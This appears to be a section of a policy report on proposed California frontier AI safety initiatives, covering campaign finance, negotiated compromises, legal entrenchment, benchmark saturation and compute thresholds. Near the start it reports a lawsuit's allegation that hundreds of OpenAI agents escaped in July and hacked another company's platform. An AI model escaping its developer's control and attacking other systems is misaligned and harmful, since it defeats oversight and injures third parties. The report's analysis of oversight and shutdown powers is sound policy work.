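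Catastrophic risk may be harder to campaign on than child safety because most voters know a child who uses a chatbot, but few have seen an AI system escape its developer's control. That may be changing. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five AI developers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July and hacked another company's platform. Walters recounts that Jerry Brown, who signed the CCPA as governor, now warns that terrorists could use AI to engineer a pathogen that kills millions.

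Politicians in Sacramento also have a reason to be more cautious than voters. Walters points out that these politicians want to get tougher on AI but rely on tax revenue from AI companies' rising share prices.

Even so, the state has begun to act without a ballot threat. In September 2026, Newsom told agencies to draft AI safety rules, reviving the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In November, he released recommendations that would let officials order an emergency shutdown of dangerous AI systems (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Legislators opened their new session in December with bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

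The year's accidents seem to have influenced officials more than Oldham's initiative did. A ballot threat would add little if the new bills pass, but it would matter more if the next governor vetoed them, because a governor cannot veto an initiative.

### Money and allies

At 2024 prices, the petition alone would cost about $8.2 million. The 2028 figure will differ because the number of signatures required depends on how many people voted for governor in November 2026. Every additional million votes adds 50,000 signatures to the requirement and about $750,000 to the cost.

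The autumn campaign could cost far more. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates opposed to regulating AI, had raised over $125 million by May 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that the network's founders modeled it on a cryptocurrency committee that spent $10 million against Katie Porter's 2024 Senate campaign in California.

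Leading the Future has concentrated on candidates, so the $125 million shows how much the industry can raise but not how much it would spend against an initiative. Still, a measure like Oldham's would give companies more reason to spend than the privacy initiative did. A developer could lose its lead over competitors during a six-month delay, and that lead may be worth much more than a $100 million campaign.

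Heavy spending could also backfire. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, but he was backing away from the group after intense criticism, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the privacy initiative under similar pressure in 2018. The companies also disagree about regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, but its opposition to Oldham's measures suggests that a company can favor disclosure rules and still fight a commission with power over its releases.

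It is less clear who would pay for the other side. Of the four people CANI appealed to, Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop frontier models. Musk might pay for a measure against OpenAI's restructuring, but a general safety law would also bind his company. Politico (2026) reported that Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager and critic of the technology industry, spent his own money on a campaign for governor. He could pay for an initiative, but there is no sign that he plans to.

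A labor union is another possibility. CalMatters' *California union’s billionaire tax qualifies for ballot amid fierce opposition* (2026) reports that a health workers' union qualified a tax on billionaires for the ballot in June 2026, despite fierce opposition from the people who would pay it. Oldham's provisions on displaced workers might have appealed to unions if he had approached them before filing.

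The groups behind the November lawsuit could join a coalition. They include Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed Proposition 24, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. A sponsor would be wise to involve such groups during drafting, since opposition from other children's advocates probably ended the chatbot initiative.

### Prospects for 2028

By December 2026, no sponsor appeared to have filed a frontier AI initiative for California's 2028 ballot, and none seemed to be under way in another state. But the 2028 cycle was already open. Gotta (2026) reported in *Effort to repeal California’s top-two 'jungle' primary system is closer to qualifying* that by July the state had cleared an initiative on primary elections for signature gathering.

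The 2028 election falls on November 7, so the last day to withdraw an initiative will be June 29. A sponsor who wants the full 180 days for signatures should file by about late August 2027. The legislature will probably sit until mid-September that year, so the sponsor would have to file before knowing which AI bills would pass or whether the governor would sign them. Starting late, as Oldham did, would hurt a sponsor much more than withdrawing an unnecessary initiative in October.

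OpenAI also expects AI to matter in the 2028 election. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, has written a memo on the election that compares supporting a data center moratorium to voting for the Iraq war, according to *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Companies might also wait for Congress, which could suspend state rules on AI development before Californians vote. Oldham's text included a list meant to limit which kinds of federal law could preempt it, but a state law cannot set that limit. The more likely federal preemption looks, the less companies should concede to get an initiative withdrawn.

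### What a bargain might trade away

Nobody negotiated over Oldham's measure, so any account of a possible deal is inference. The table is based on the measure's main provisions and on the assumption that companies would object to much the same things as in earlier negotiations.

| Provision | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Delays of up to 180 days | Competitors could release first | Notice to the state, with no power to delay |
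| Private suits to stop violations | Any resident could take a company to court | Enforcement by the Attorney General alone |
| Penalties of up to 20 percent of California revenue | The cost grows with the company | A fixed maximum above SB 53's $1 million |
| Felonies | Executives could go to prison | Civil penalties |
| State review of protection plans | Officials would judge each company's safety practices | Independent audits |

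A sponsor would probably give up private suits first, as happened in the privacy deal and in the merger of the chatbot initiatives. That concession might be acceptable because Oldham's version offered no damages and the November lawsuit is already testing whether groups can seek similar court orders under general consumer law. The sponsor might also lose little by dropping the felonies if the civil penalties stayed high.

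Giving up the power to delay a release would be much more serious, because the company would still decide whether to release a model even if an audit showed it was dangerous. Emergency shutdowns would help only once the danger was imminent, and Newsom's recommendations already include them, so a sponsor should not give up much to get them.

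## Should frontier AI safety rules be hard to change?

Oldham's initiative would have let California's legislature strengthen its AI rules by a two-thirds vote, but weaken them only with the voters' approval. A sponsor who traded such a measure for a statute would give up that protection. How much the sponsor would lose is unclear, because AI may change faster than a law that is hard to amend.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes entrenchment as making political change harder than it would otherwise be. American courts and scholars generally hold that one legislature cannot bind the next. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues that legislatures should be allowed to do so, a view almost nobody else held at the time. California's voters can bind the legislature, so an initiative is the obvious way for the state to entrench an AI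 law.

### The case for protection

Levinson and Sachs discuss the legal scholar Richard Lazarus's proposal for a climate law that later officials would find hard to undo. Lazarus expected powerful economic interests to wear down any serious climate law. He thought the danger of catastrophe justified making it harder for future legislators to override their predecessors' judgment.

Frontier AI raises a similar problem. A safety rule costs a few rich companies money every year, and they know roughly how much. It protects nearly everyone else, but if it works, the accident it prevents never happens, so nobody can tell that they benefited. Voters pay attention after an accident and then lose interest, while the companies employ lobbyists all year.

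The law's defenders also have to win every year, because a single loss could undo it. If opponents have a 10 percent chance each year of passing a bill that guts the law, it has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. An amendment clause that cut the yearly risk to 2 percent would raise that chance to 82 percent.

Posner and Vermeule add that a government that cannot easily repudiate its debts can borrow more cheaply, because lenders trust its commitment to repay. Similarly, a developer will spend less on a five-year program to secure its models if it expects legislators to drop the requirement next year. A company that complies early loses the most from repeal, because it has spent money that its competitors have not.

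Legislators may even want to restrain themselves. Posner and Vermeule give the example of military base closures. Members of Congress might all agree that some bases must close, yet each expects to give in to local pressure, so they can do better by handing the choice to an independent commission. A California legislator who supports AI safety rules might likewise give way when a large employer in her district threatens to leave.

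Most of this would apply to any rule that burdens a concentrated industry. AI is different because some mistakes may be irreversible. Legislators can repeal a bad exemption to a privacy law after seeing the results, but repeal would come too late if an exemption from an AI safety law led to a catastrophe.

### The case against

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, use SB 1047 to show how quickly a definition can become outdated. The vetoed bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. That figure leaves out earlier work, but even several times that amount would have been far below the cutoff.

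Newsom's experts had the same worry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended thresholds that officials could readily update "to avoid ossification". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, also recommends that any threshold in law be changeable, and cites the computing power used in pre-training as an example of a measure that went wrong.

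Winter and Bullock warn that amending a statute could take many months. California can do it faster. Its legislators passed the first corrections to the CCPA nine weeks after the governor signed it. The warning is therefore a much stronger argument against a supermajority rule than against ordinary statutes.

Drafters also mispredict what the technology will do. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. With AI, drafters may not know which rule is safer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A fixed rule delaying the release of such models could keep them from attackers, but also from the people who need to repair the software.

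Whether entrenchment is wise also depends on who writes the law. OpenAI's chatbot initiative would have required a two-thirds vote to change rules much like those the company already had to follow, and Uber and Lyft protected their own exemption in Proposition 22 by requiring a seven-eighths vote to change it. Companies can afford petitions more easily than safety groups can, so broad support for entrenchment could leave California with weak laws that are hard to change. A clause that lets a simple majority strengthen the law reduces this danger, provided the law's stated purpose is to protect the public. Proposition 22's purposes favored the companies, so a clause allowing changes that "further" those purposes would not have helped anyone who wanted stricter rules.

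*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the idea that law should keep up with technology. It argues that rules tailored to a technology can make the law less adaptable and less coherent, and that a well-designed legal system rarely needs them. This is a good argument for broad duties, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which does not become obsolete when developers find a new training method. But courts mostly apply such duties after someone has been hurt, and a regulator that wants to examine a model before release still has to decide which models to examine.

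### How Oldham's measure would have aged

Oldham's text named four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, HumanEval tests programming, and MATH and GSM8K test mathematics. Until the new AI Safety Commission wrote its own definition, a 20 percent improvement on any of them would have counted as a "capability expansion", which a company normally had to report in advance.

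The text did not say whether 20 percent meant 20 points or a fifth more than the old score. A model could meet the first reading only if the old score was 80 percent or lower, and the second only if that score was about 83 percent or lower. Frontier models now routinely score above 90 percent on MMLU, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), so further gains on that test could not have triggered the rule.

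Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) show in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that this problem is common. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on 60 benchmarks with the uncertainty in measuring that gap. On 29 benchmarks the gap was less than about 0.6 times the uncertainty, so the scores were weak evidence of which model was better. They give HumanEval as a familiar example of a test that no longer separates the best models.

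Using newer tests only partly solves the problem. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43 percent of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. A sponsor could therefore choose a good test when filing an initiative and find it nearly useless by the vote. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

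Companies have also stopped publishing some of these scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported results for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH. The commission would have needed to run the tests itself or make the companies do so.

The benchmark rule was one of seven alternative tests for reporting, so the measure would still have covered many advances. For example, a company would have had to report a system that used 50 percent more computing power than its previous best, or a first deployment in medical diagnosis. The gap would have mattered most for a model that became more capable through better methods without meeting any of the other tests. The commission could also have replaced the four benchmarks simply by giving notice.

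Oldham had clearly considered that the rules could become outdated. The commission would have had to review its technical definitions at least once a year. It would also have had to update the capability threshold, which determined which systems the law covered, within 90 days if AI systems showed abilities well beyond those anticipated. In an emergency, four of the seven commissioners or the governor could have started a faster review. The resulting threshold would have taken effect on publication and lapsed after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through normal rulemaking.

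On paper, an ordinary update could have taken about eight months to bind a newly covered company: 90 days for the commission to act, up to 60 for the change to take effect, and 90 for the company to comply. It might have taken much longer, because the commission had to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedure. The privacy agency took 20 months to go from its first draft rules on automated decisions to a final vote.

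Opponents could also have benefited from the timetable just by slowing the commission down. The interim capability threshold would have expired 150 days after the commission began work, even if no replacement was ready. Companies that had already registered would have remained covered, but a company that reached the frontier after that date would not have been covered until the commission finished.

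In addition to the two-thirds rule, the amendment clause required voters' approval for any amendment that narrowed the law's coverage, weakened enforcement, reduced the commission's authority or limited what companies had to do about harm. Even all 120 legislators voting together could not make these changes on their own. But the clause applied only to the legislature. A majority of the seven commissioners could have narrowed the commission's own definitions, and so the law's coverage, by regulation. The text required the commission to review those definitions if they covered systems that posed no material risk.

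Oldham tried to make the commissioners hard to influence. They would have served six-year terms, been removable only for cause, and been barred from working for a frontier AI company for five years after leaving. The provision on court review was less balanced. It would have let "any person subject to this Act" challenge the capability threshold, which in practice meant the companies. Residents who thought the threshold too lenient would have had to rely on general administrative law.

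The commission could not change some of the definitions. For example, the measure exempted models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, were publicly available under an open license. If these models had become as dangerous as closed ones, extending the measure to them would have required a two-thirds vote in each house of the Legislature.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar division. The European Commission can update the law's computing thresholds and add benchmarks without full parliamentary approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). But Winter and Bullock point out that the Commission cannot change the decision to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. That decision has already caused confusion over when a modified model counts as a new one.

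### Four designs under pressure

A useful test of different laws is how well each would hold up against a new technical fact and a lobbying campaign. Suppose the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A developer can now make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers questions, without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not address this. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who also list fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model as ways to stay under a training threshold. In this example, a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and matches frontier models by running it longer on each problem, and safety groups want the law to cover that model.

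Meanwhile, other companies lobby to raise the threshold to 10²⁷, which would free several of them from the law.

| Design | To cover the new model | To raise the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | 41 Assembly members and 21 senators | The same |
| Two-thirds rule | 54 Assembly members and 27 senators | The same |
| Majority can strengthen, only voters can weaken | 41 Assembly members and 21 senators | A statewide vote |
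| Fixed duties, thresholds set by a commission | A majority of the commission | The same |

The first three designs also require the governor's signature to cover the new model.

Under an ordinary statute, both changes are equally easy, so the result depends on who has more influence in Sacramento that year. A sympathetic governor can still protect the law with a veto, as with SB 53.

A **two-thirds rule** makes it harder to respond to the new fact, because 14 senators can block a fix for the gap or demand concessions in return. It works better against the lobbying campaign, unless the companies persuade nearly all legislators, as they did in the Assembly's 2019 vote to narrow the CCPA. For a technology that changes this quickly, the protection against lobbying doesn't seem to justify making the law so hard to update.

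The strengthening-only design handles both situations well at first. Legislators can close the gap with an ordinary bill, and the companies have to win an election. It causes problems later because legislators can lower the threshold but not raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would use 16 times as much computing power after two years and 256 times as much after four. A fixed threshold would cover more and more models that are far from the frontier, unless the law also had another test, such as revenue. The companies would then have a reasonable complaint to take to the voters, and might use it to attack the whole law.

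**Delegated thresholds** are the fastest to update, but companies need to persuade only a few officials to change them. Levinson and Sachs cite Jonathan Macey's argument that an agency regulating a single industry is more likely to strengthen that industry's influence than one regulating many. An AI safety commission would regulate a single industry. But Levinson and Sachs also describe delegation as a form of entrenchment, since a well-insulated agency can outlast the politicians who created it. Much depends on who appoints the officials, and the privacy agency's retreat on automated decisions shows that a voter-approved law does not solve that problem.

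A combination would probably work best. Voters or legislators could fix the duties, such as testing, reporting and audits, and let a commission set the thresholds that determine which models are covered. A simple majority of commissioners could extend the law to more models. Removing models could require five of seven votes and published evidence that those models lacked dangerous abilities, and any resident could challenge the decision in court. These requirements would delay some sensible corrections. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions could limit such delays, but companies would lobby for those exemptions too.

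### What counts as weakening

If a law treats amendments that strengthen it differently from those that weaken it, someone has to decide which kind each amendment is. Raising a computing threshold looks like weakening, because the law then covers fewer models. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a threshold that rises over time so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. Under Oldham's clause, legislators would have needed a statewide vote to make this routine adjustment.

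Replacing one test with another is harder to classify. Suppose a computing threshold covers ten models, and legislators replace it with a test for dangerous abilities that covers eight of those ten and three smaller models that the threshold missed. The law now covers more models, and probably more of the risk, but it no longer covers two of the large models. A court could reasonably call this change a narrowing or a broadening.

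Oldham's ban on reducing the commission's authority could have caused similar trouble. If the commission was short of staff, legislators might have wanted to move its emergency powers to an agency that could use them within hours. The move would have made the public safer, but it would clearly have reduced the commission's authority.

Legislators can also weaken a law without amending its text. Posner and Vermeule imagine a protected ban on bicycles in a park. A later legislature could define "bicycle" to mean only machines made before 1900, order the police to concentrate on litter, cut cyclists' taxes to offset their fines, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". For an AI law, the equivalents might be a narrow definition of "training", an instruction to the Attorney General to pursue other cases, or a tax credit for companies that have paid penalties.

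Posner and Vermeule are not very worried about this, because judges already have to recognize disguised conflicts between laws, such as transactions designed to avoid tax. California's courts have also struck down an indirect attempt to weaken an initiative. But a judge can more easily spot an evasive redefinition of "bicycle" than of "training run." If experts disagree about whether a technical change will exempt dangerous models from the law, a court that presumes legislation valid may well uphold the change.

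Drafters could avoid some disputes with a threshold that rises as the frontier advances, without amendment. For example, a law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest known training run. But a company might not know before training a model whether the law would apply, an uncertainty SB 53 was written to avoid.

### Protection without a supermajority

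Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians often entrench a policy by giving people a reason to defend it. Congress can repeal Social Security, the federal pension program, by an ordinary vote, but millions of retirees would object. Lazarus suggested entrenching climate policy in a similar way, through tradable emissions permits whose owners would lose money if Congress abandoned the program.

This matters to a sponsor who accepts a statute, because the legislature can include such provisions by simple majority. Mandatory audits would create firms that depended on AI safety law for business and had the money and expertise to oppose its repeal. SB 53 lost this possible group of defenders when legislators removed its audit requirement in 2025. However, auditors could also defend outdated tests because they were paid to run them.

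Expiry dates can also help if drafters put them on the exemptions and leave the duties permanent. Companies then have to win a new vote to keep an exemption, while the law's defenders only have to block the renewal. The CCPA's exemption for employee data expired this way in 2023.
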